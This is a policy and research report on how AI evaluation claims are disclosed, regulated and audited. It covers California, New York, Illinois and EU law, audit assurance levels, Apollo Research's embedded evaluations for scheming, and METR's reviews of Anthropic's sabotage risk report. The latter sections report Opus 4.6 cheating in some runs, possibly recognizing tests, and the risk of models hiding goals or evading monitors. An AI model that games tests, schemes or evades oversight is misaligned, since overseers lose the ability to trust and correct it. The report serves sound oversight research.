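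The Texas case involved much higher stakes. Pieces Technologies sold software that summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff, and at least four major hospitals in the state were giving it patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. After an investigation, the Texas Attorney General concluded in September 2024 that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals. The Attorney General's announcement didn't give a corrected rate. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure.

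The figure would have been very hard to support. If it referred to summaries, Pieces would have needed reviewers to check about 300,000 of them without finding a severe error. A hospital, which has both the summaries and the original records, could have refuted the figure much more easily. At the advertised rate, a sample of 1,000 summaries would have only a 1% chance of containing a severe error, so finding one would have been strong evidence against the figure.

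Pieces paid no money under the settlement, a formal promise called an assurance of voluntary compliance. When it advertises a metric, it must either explain what the metric means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor and keep its claims in line with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about its products' known limitations and potentially harmful uses. The terms last five years.

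Federal enforcement policy has since become more favourable to AI companies. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, after the Trump administration told it to review orders that burden AI innovation. Rytr's case was about how customers might misuse its tool, though, not about an unsupported claim by the seller, as Workado's was. The FTC had approved the Workado order under the same chairman a few months before it cancelled Rytr's, which suggests that it still treats inflated accuracy figures as ordinary deceptive advertising.

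### Evidence through contracts

A business customer can ask for evidence before it pays, without waiting for a regulator. *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) suggests that buyers use the Pieces terms as questions for AI vendors. A hospital could ask what counts as a severe hallucination, how many summaries the vendor checked, who checked them and whether the summaries came from hospitals like its own. It could then run a trial on its own records, with a pass mark that both sides agree on beforehand.

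The contract has to ensure that the product keeps performing as it did in the trial. The buyer needs to know which version it is getting and to be told of any changes early enough to rerun the trial before they take effect. It also needs a remedy if the product falls below the agreed level, such as a refund or the right to leave without penalty. It would also help if buyers could share test results with other customers, since otherwise each hospital has to discover the same fault on its own.

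Asking vendors for results is much less effective if nothing depends on their answer. The US local governments mentioned earlier used a form to ask vendors for performance levels, and more than half of the factsheets they got back had no results. Buyers can instead reject bids that leave the question blank. This works best for large buyers and groups of buyers. A ten-person firm that buys access to a leading model will usually have to accept the standard terms, although EU law entitles companies that build on such models to some documentation without negotiating.

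An individual user has even less leverage. The user can't negotiate the terms, and one lost subscription won't persuade a company to open its test records. Suing is rarely worth the money. Someone who paid for Workado's detector for the whole year it was on sale would have spent less than $600, which wouldn't cover many hours of a lawyer's time.

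## What must developers disclose by law, and to whom?

Customers who can't bargain for evidence have to rely on what the law makes developers disclose. In the invented virology result used earlier, the model answered 124 of 200 questions correctly, against a safeguard line of 65%. Suppose a large company sells this model in the United States and Europe, and ran the test to assess the risk of biological weapons. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws that apply to this result, but none of the three states requires the developer to send the 200 answers to any official. The public sees only a summary that the developer writes.

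### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework that describes their thresholds for dangerous abilities. When they release a model, they must also publish a "transparency report" that summarizes their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains these summaries meets this requirement.

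A frontier developer with less revenue has to publish little more than the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. If such a company had made the virology model, the law would not have required it to publish any test results.

The Act is about catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The virology claim falls within this definition, but claims that the model writes better code or rarely hallucinates normally don't. Buyers who doubt those claims have to rely on consumer law and their contracts.

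The Act sets no minimum content for a summary. The developer might satisfy it with one sentence saying that the model scored below the threshold, and leave out the number of questions, the refusals and the confidence interval. It may also redact what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years, but the Act gives no official an express right to inspect that original. If the developer simply leaves a detail out of its summary, it doesn't have to explain the omission.

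Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. These summaries are exempt from public records law. They cover internal use rather than adding detail to the public report, so if the virology test concerned only the public release, the office would learn no more about it than the public does. The office must review reports of critical safety incidents, but the Act doesn't require it to review the risk summaries.

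A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The ban covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clause refers only to large ones.

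If an automatic grader had wrongly failed six answers in the virology test and the developer had reasonably trusted it, the good-faith exemption would probably apply. If the developer had instead run the test five times and published only the lowest score, a court might well find the statement misleading, but the Attorney General would first have to learn about the other four runs. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but the law's text supports its reading, because it gives nobody a routine duty to compare the summary with the evidence.

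That makes the whistleblower provisions important. If employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents have reasonable cause to report a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority, a developer may not prevent them from doing so or punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An engineer who saw all five virology scores would probably be covered by these provisions, but a marketing employee who saw them would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

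According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of California's SB 53 included independent audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed them in response to opposition.

### Holding a developer to its own framework

The Attorney General can also seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. If the invented framework required safeguards at a score of 65%, releasing a model without them after it scored 67% would be a clear breach. Real frameworks are rarely this specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate"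 for important actions, and all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

Nuclear power is a demanding standard for a young industry, so the low totals are less informative than the vague wording. Stelling and colleagues also point out that what counts as violating a framework under SB 53 is still legally unclear. The threat of a penalty might even encourage companies to write vaguely, because it is hard to prove that a company failed to act "as appropriate". However, Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks from before the Act took effect, and companies may have tightened theirs since.

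A developer can also change its own thresholds, and it has 30 days to publish a material change to the framework, with a justification. In principle, it could raise the virology threshold to 70%, release a model that scored 67%, and publish the new threshold a few weeks later. Readers would still see the change eventually, which they might not if publication were voluntary.

### New York and Illinois

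New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The provisions on evaluation results in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follow California's almost word for word. The public gets the same summaries, and the developer has the same power to redact. As in California, officials receive confidential summaries about internal use, but in New York a developer needs the regulator's agreement to send them less often than every three months.

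The bigger difference is that New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services to administer the Act. Large developers must register with the office and share its costs. The office can also consider adding reporting or publication requirements by regulation, so it could try to make developers disclose the number of questions and a confidence interval without a new law. The maximum penalty for a false statement is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act doesn't give customers a right to sue, and it has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

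The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". That would help projects such as Evaluation Cards, although they would still lack any details the developer left out.

Illinois also requires an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other two states has such a rule. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. It checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains both the reporting duties and the ban on false statements,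 so the audit covers whether the 62% claim is honest. However, the auditor might not re-mark any answers, because it only has to report whether the developer "substantially complied".

The state sees less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a short summary and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The developer can still redact the report if those officials ask for access to it. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same maximum penalties as New York's law and confirms that only the Attorney General can enforce the Act.

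Massachusetts could require the testing itself to be independent. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the state Senate passed a provision in July for independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill has no such provision. The bill lapses if the two chambers don't agree on a text by January 5, 2027.

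### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those developers on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, left both in place. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Developers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

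Under the Act, regulators and downstream developers receive different documents. A developer must keep technical documentation and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For models with "systemic risk", the documentation must include the evaluation results and a detailed description of how the developer tested the model. A model falls into that group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

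Downstream developers are entitled to information that gives them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The Act's minimum list includes the intended tasks, input and output formats, licence and training data, but not evaluation results. A company building a tool for virology laboratories would therefore have a right to some documentation, but that documentation might not include the 62% figure.

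The Code of Practice sets more specific rules. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show this another way. The Code's safety and security chapter requires a signatory to give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model with systemic risk, or within a short grace period in some cases. The report must explain how the developer ran and scored its evaluations and how it elicited the model's abilities. Only national security law can justify redacting the AI Office's copy.

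The model report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can request more. Five answers would show an official what the virology test was like but would be a weak check on the grading. If the grader had wrongly failed six of the 200 answers, a random sample of five would have a 14% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 50 would have an 83% chance.

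Signatories must normally have independent external evaluators test the model too. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The AI Office receives the external reports where they are available.

The public is entitled to much less. A signatory publishes a summary of its model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards. A European who wanted to check the virology claim might learn more from the report the same developer published to comply with California law.

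The European Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds for a fine include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. In California, a $1 million penalty would be at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

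### The virology result under the four laws

| Law | Who receives the full result | Who gets a summary | Who may redact | Who checks | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody automatically | The public | The developer | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody automatically | The public | The developer | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
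| Illinois SB 315, with audits from 2028 | The auditor, if reasonably necessary for the audit | The public | The developer, including in the state's copy of the audit report | An auditor every year; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, for signatories of the Code | The AI Office gets the results with sample answers, and can request more | The public, in some cases | The developer, in the public version | The AI Office and, in most cases, external evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a misleading reply to the Commission |

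### Three proposals in Congress

Three federal proposals would rely less on developers' own summaries and more on tests run by others. None had become law by December 4, 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

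Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. In the virology case, those evaluators could see the answers as the model produced them, and presumably rerun the test with the safeguards off. The government would also set the safety standards, so the developer's 65% threshold would no longer decide the outcome. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three, but worry that most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

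Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would leave the testing to independent verification organizations. Under FRONTIER, a verifier could confirm that a model scored 62%, but there would be no federal standard for deciding whether that score was safe. The government could still step in if it judged the model dangerous.

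Successive versions of Trahan's proposal have differed on who receives the evidence. In the June draft, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, state attorneys general could opt in to receive all the non-public information from its transparency, auditing and verification rules, according to a question-and-answer document from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the industry objected to that draft's audits and data-sharing requirements. The July version would have a new under secretary of commerce license and oversee the verifiers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would also have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, but the revised bill would let stronger state laws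 stand.

### The White House's unpublished framework

Congress is debating what developers should disclose. Meanwhile, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right had urged the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework.

A reader without the text can't tell which tests a company has agreed to, who receives the results or what happens after a bad result. If the virology developer announced that its model had passed testing under the framework, outsiders couldn't judge what "passed" meant. The framework may also matter more than the word "voluntary" suggests. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's requirement for government approval in effect formalizes the Trump administration's current approach, so an unpublished document could affect which models the public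 gets to use.

The risks of misuse and gaming could justify keeping any test questions in the framework secret, but they don't justify withholding the names of the participating companies, the point at which testing starts or the rules for sharing results. The White House later set a December 31 deadline for developers to hire outside auditors, under a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord. Knowing that a company has hired an auditor doesn't reveal what the government's own testing involves.

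### Public disclosure or disclosure to regulators only

California's legislature gave reasons for both public disclosure and confidentiality in the same Act. It found that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust, but also that incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports may contain information that would threaten public safety if made public.

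The best practical argument for publication is that outsiders find problems officials may never look for, as SecureBio did with OpenAI's virology results and physicists did with benchmark answer keys. Downstream developers and customers also can't use a report that only a regulator can see. If a regulator received a worrying result and did nothing, nobody outside would know to complain.

Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold some details, such as the software and prompts a developer uses for elicitation. But knowing the number of questions or refusals would hardly help a competitor build a better model, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold those figures.

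Security is a stronger reason for secrecy, especially for the questions and correct answers in a virology test. It is less clear that security justifies withholding the score. Publishing a score that shows one model is much better than others at laboratory troubleshooting could help a malicious user choose a model, but a determined user could find the best one by trying several. Withholding the score would also deprive everyone else of an important warning.

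Developers may write more frankly when only officials will read the document. A company might tell the AI Office that two of its scientists disagreed about the 65% line, but leave this out of a document that journalists and lawyers will study. Confidentiality doesn't guarantee frankness, though, and an official who has only the developer's account can't easily tell whether something is missing.

A law can combine the two approaches by requiring developers to publish a summary and give the regulator the full version. The EU's Code comes close to this, although its public summary is optional in some cases. In the three American states, officials get the same summary as everyone else for evaluations of public releases, so a developer that withholds information from potential attackers also withholds it from the regulator.

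Regulators also need staff who can use what they receive. New York's fees provide money for its office, while SB 53 has no comparable fee for California's emergency office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the July version of that bill for creating the office in a single line of its definitions, then giving it 180 days to produce all the required regulations and reporting systems. Even with enough staff, regulators may lack the methods to do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued, in a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, that severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits all depend on methods that don't exist yet. That seems too sweeping for reporting, since STREAM already sets out what a comparable report on biological tests should contain, but it is fairer for judging how much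 risk a given score implies.

By a rough estimate, checking the marks in developers' reports would take far more staff than reading the reports. Suppose ten developers each publish four 300-page reports a year. One person reading 50 pages a day could finish all 12,000 pages in 240 working days. If each report covered 50 tests the size of the virology test, and an expert needed ten minutes per answer, re-marking everything would take about 1,700 hours per report, or roughly 40 full-time experts for all 40 reports. Re-marking a random quarter of the answers would take about ten experts and still have an 83% chance of finding at least one of the six wrong marks in the virology test. A government could afford a team of that size, but in California, New York and Illinois, developers don't have to send the government any answers to mark.

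## What does an audit of an evaluation claim involve?

An auditor can ask for the 200 virology answers and the records behind them, which the three American states do not automatically receive. Brundage and colleagues give auditors two jobs, verifying what a company claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. The results can differ, since an auditor might confirm that the invented developer's model scored 62% but also find that the questions had little to do with real laboratory work.

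### From claim to conclusion

An auditor first needs a claim that evidence could show to be false. "Our model is below the safeguard line" is too vague, but an auditor could check "With safeguards off and thorough elicitation, this version of the model correctly answers fewer than 65% of questions like these, and we chose the 65% line before the test." OpenAI similarly asks anyone who reports an evaluation to specify the claim that the test set-up was meant to check. The auditor also needs criteria for judging the company, which can come from its safety framework, a law or a reporting standard such as STREAM.

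The two sides then agree on scope and access. A narrow scope can make a correct finding misleading, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The audited version of the model may be the best behaved of several, or the developer may loosen a filter after the auditor leaves. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still do harm once someone gives it tools and a long task. A company with a well-protected public service may store the model's weights (the numbers that define it) so carelessly that a thief could steal them and run the model without safeguards.

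The auditor then examines the raw answers, the logs of every run, and the record of when the company chose 65%, and interviews the staff who ran the test. Companies also give auditors "representations", which are formal statements that certain facts are true. An auditor can't check all of these, and a conclusion that relies heavily on them is weaker. If the company withholds the logs without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as in other kinds of auditing. A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one.

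Some tests need repeating. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that outside assessors usually rerun results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The virology score is a clear candidate. Suppose five reruns on the same questions average 65%. With the run-to-run variation assumed earlier (a standard deviation of about 2.9 points), a single, honestly reported run would score 3 or more points below that average about one time in six. The reruns would justify suspicion, but an auditor would need the logs to find out whether the company had discarded four better scores.

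The auditor could check the marking by starting with the 76 answers marked wrong, because this developer benefits from a low score. An expert would need about 13 hours to re-mark them at ten minutes each. The expert should also re-mark a sample of the 124 answers marked correct, to catch errors in the other direction. The auditor may also need to write new questions, because repeating a badly designed test would reproduce its flaws.

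Before publishing, the auditor gives the company a chance to correct factual errors. The company might point out, for example, that a server fault caused the ten refusals. It could also use this step to bargain over the conclusion. If the auditor publishes the original findings next to the revised ones, readers can see what changed.

The conclusion doesn't have to be a pass or a fail. In the virology case, it might be:

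> The model answered 124 of 200 questions correctly in the published run, as the company states. With safeguards off, it averaged 67% over five runs. The evidence does not support the claim that the model scores below 65%. We examined one version of the model for six weeks and relied on the company's statement that its logs were complete.

The last sentence is there so that readers know what the auditor took on trust. *Audit Cards* (2025) draws on a survey of 25 earlier works to offer a template for reporting this kind of context, including the evaluators' design choices and the reasons for them.

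An audit's conclusion can become misleading within days if the developer changes the model's settings. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to expire automatically when a key assumption stops being true. They suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would also trigger a review, and software would continuously monitor the settings that change fastest.

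### The four AI Assurance Levels

An assurance level indicates how much confidence an audit can support. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Scope | Access | Reliance on the company's word | Duration and cost | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | One AI system and the decisions about it | Outputs and word probabilities from several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Heavy | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | "We found no evidence of this dangerous ability in three weeks of testing" |
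| 2: moderate | One or more systems, and company practices | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff interviews | Partial: the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes that the samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving anyone | Months; $1 million or more | "We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules" |
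| 3: high | The whole company | All model internals, training data and detailed logs; authority to examine anything | Small: the auditor assumes that the monitoring works | Several years; several million dollars a year | "The company has had no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size" |
| 4: very high | The whole company, including its hardware | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Almost none | Continuous; several million dollars a year | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" |

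Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1, which they recommend as a minimum for frontier AI. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. In January 2026, they guessed that level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year and that, if large investments began soon, level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027.

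In the virology case, a level 1 auditor could put new questions to the model with the filters off, but would have to take the company's word that it ran the original test only once. A level 2 auditor would have a reasonable chance of finding the other four runs, because cherry-picked results are among the faults this level is meant to catch. If the company had deliberately hidden those runs, finding them would probably require level 3, while level 4 is meant for companies that would forge the logs.

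The name of level 1 comes from a distinction in financial accounting. Accountants who review a company's interim accounts usually give *limited assurance*. They mostly question managers and look for figures that don't fit, then report that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the accounts are materially wrong. A full annual audit gives *reasonable assurance*, which is high but not absolute. Auditors test the records, for example by confirming balances with the bank, and give an opinion that the accounts are fair.

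The sample conclusion for level 1 has the same negative form as a limited review, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't call work at this level an audit. Level 2 allows positive statements but still falls short of a financial audit in detecting deception. Financial auditors giving reasonable assurance have to look for material misstatements caused by fraud as well as by error, although they can miss well-hidden fraud. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at levels 1 and 2 to find errors but probably not deliberate deception, so an investor who hears that an AI company "passed its audit" could easily overestimate how much assurance the audit provides.

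### Claims, frameworks and tests as starting points

Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, starts from the claims a developer needs to make. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design in which embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly subverts its developers in pursuit of goals they didn't intend. A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

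1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. The developer would have detected any reasoning about subversion.

Each claim needs different evidence, and testing the finished model helps mainly with the second. A single logged attempt would refute the third, but confirming it is very hard. If evaluators read a random 3,000 of a million internal sessions and found no attempts, there could still be about 1,000 in the full set. The third claim also depends on the fourth, because clean logs are weak evidence if the model can plan without leaving a trace.

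Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI and examine one area for each claim. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a longer arrangement, with continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns.

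A compliance review instead checks whether a developer is following its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes how an outsider could conduct one. The company has to decide who conducts the review and when, what the reviewer may see, how to judge compliance, what to publish, and how the findings affect later decisions. For each of these, the paper suggests options from minimalist to comprehensive. According to the paper, reviews are likely to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but they also bring extra expense, security risks and possible damage to the company's reputation.

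In the virology case, a compliance reviewer would check whether the developer did what its framework requires for a score of 62%. A reviewer who didn't also check the score itself could approve a decision that followed the framework but relied on incorrect grading.

The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessment more narrowly, leaving out regulatory compliance and broader auditing. It gives three uses for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own evaluations, testing the model by different methods, and supplying missing expertise or staff. Supplying expertise or staff may improve a test without independently checking it. Developers decide when to bring assessors in and how deeply to involve them.

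According to the forum, an assessor can confirm a result by rerunning the test, reviewing its design, or reviewing the whole argument from the results to the safety conclusion. A review of the design alone can't catch a mistake made while running the test.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measurements discussed earlier, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments about risk, starting with a pilot in October 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had concluded that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk of the model helping to cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Anthropic considered eight ways this might happen, such as tampering with safety research or poisoning the training data of later models, and made four general claims. METR rated these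 claims on the clarity of the evidence, the quality of the reasoning and whether METR agreed.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous misaligned goals | Significant issues; sufficient after revision | Mostly; fully after revision |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
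| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Significant issues | Yes |

METR worked from an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and its own tests of the model. It found the evidence clearly presented and agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but had two main objections.

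METR's first objection was that Opus 4.6 might recognize artificial test scenarios and behave better in them. METR had also seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't used the same infrastructure or detection methods for both models. Its second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do, and relied mainly on a small staff survey.

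In private correspondence, Anthropic told METR that its own experiments on one test, which measures how well a model can complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems. Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than reported. This made the result less worrying, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the other experiments.

METR sent Anthropic a draft on February 25, 2026, two weeks after the review began, and Anthropic produced a revised report on March 3. METR then removed two significant and six minor issues from an updated review. One significant issue was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, as almost the only likely source of misalignment. METR published both reviews, with the same overall verdict in each, and recommends that readers use the original.

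METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) looked more closely at the staff survey. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. The model was too good for most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

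At first, two employees thought that the model already could and three thought it likely. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned from correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question again, so the accurate count was 15 negative answers and one missing. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers can also bias the result, because it can correct mistaken alarms but not mistaken reassurance. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, though it received only summaries of those conversations.

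The form of the question was a bigger problem. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at one in a thousand, so even 16 such answers couldn't show that the risk was very low. METR also pointed out that a model could greatly speed up AI research, and create some of the same dangers, without fully automating it.

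METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a risky field of research. In its updated review, METR kept its objections to the survey's design but dropped the complaint about the missing answer because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

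These reviews most resemble what the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic review, an examination of the argument from evidence to conclusion. On the scale Brundage and colleagues proposed, they would probably be at level 1, since METR concentrated on one model and relied heavily on what Anthropic told it. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. METR still found an error that a reader of the public documents couldn't have found, because Anthropic's system card disclosed the five original answers but not that one of them had never been replaced.

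### Objections to auditing

Audits could turn into box-ticking, as Brundage and colleagues fear. A checklist might ask whether the company surveyed its staff, reported the result and clarified surprising answers. Anthropic had done all three, but METR found the main weakness by asking what the answers could prove, a question that requires judgement.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and criteria instead of just validating the company's. The drawback is that two competent auditors may then reach different conclusions about the same evidence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to make use of these differences by hosting several evaluation organizations and letting them publish their disagreements. A short checklist would still be useful for plain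 facts, such as the number of runs and refusals.

Critics can also object that auditors have no settled standards to apply. The Frontier Model Forum stated in August 2025 that standards for third-party assessment didn't yet exist. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada notes that NIST and the International Network have since published guidance on reporting evaluation results. But that guidance doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable.

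An auditor doesn't need an agreed standard of safety to establish that the model gave 124 correct answers, that the company ran the test five times, or that it chose the 65% threshold afterwards. But to judge whether a model that scores 62% is safe to release, an auditor can do little more than apply the company's own threshold or offer an expert opinion. Auditors could start checking the factual claims now, provided that nobody presents the result as a certificate of safety.

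False confidence is harder to prevent. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and an auditor may share the developer's blind spots. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations depend on assumptions that developers often can't currently justify well, such as that they have thought of all the important threats and brought out the model's full ability. They want regulators to make developers state and defend these assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

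Under that rule, a strict regulator might halt work over a model that the reviewer considers safe enough in the area reviewed. METR, for example, judged Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate but still thought the risk very low. Stating the assumptions is easier to defend because it lets readers see what a favourable conclusion depends on.

The timing of an audit can also create false confidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, so tests of the final version come too late. METR's sabotage review is similarly limited, because it relied partly on evidence that isn't available when a company decides whether to release a model. METR stated that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't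 already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

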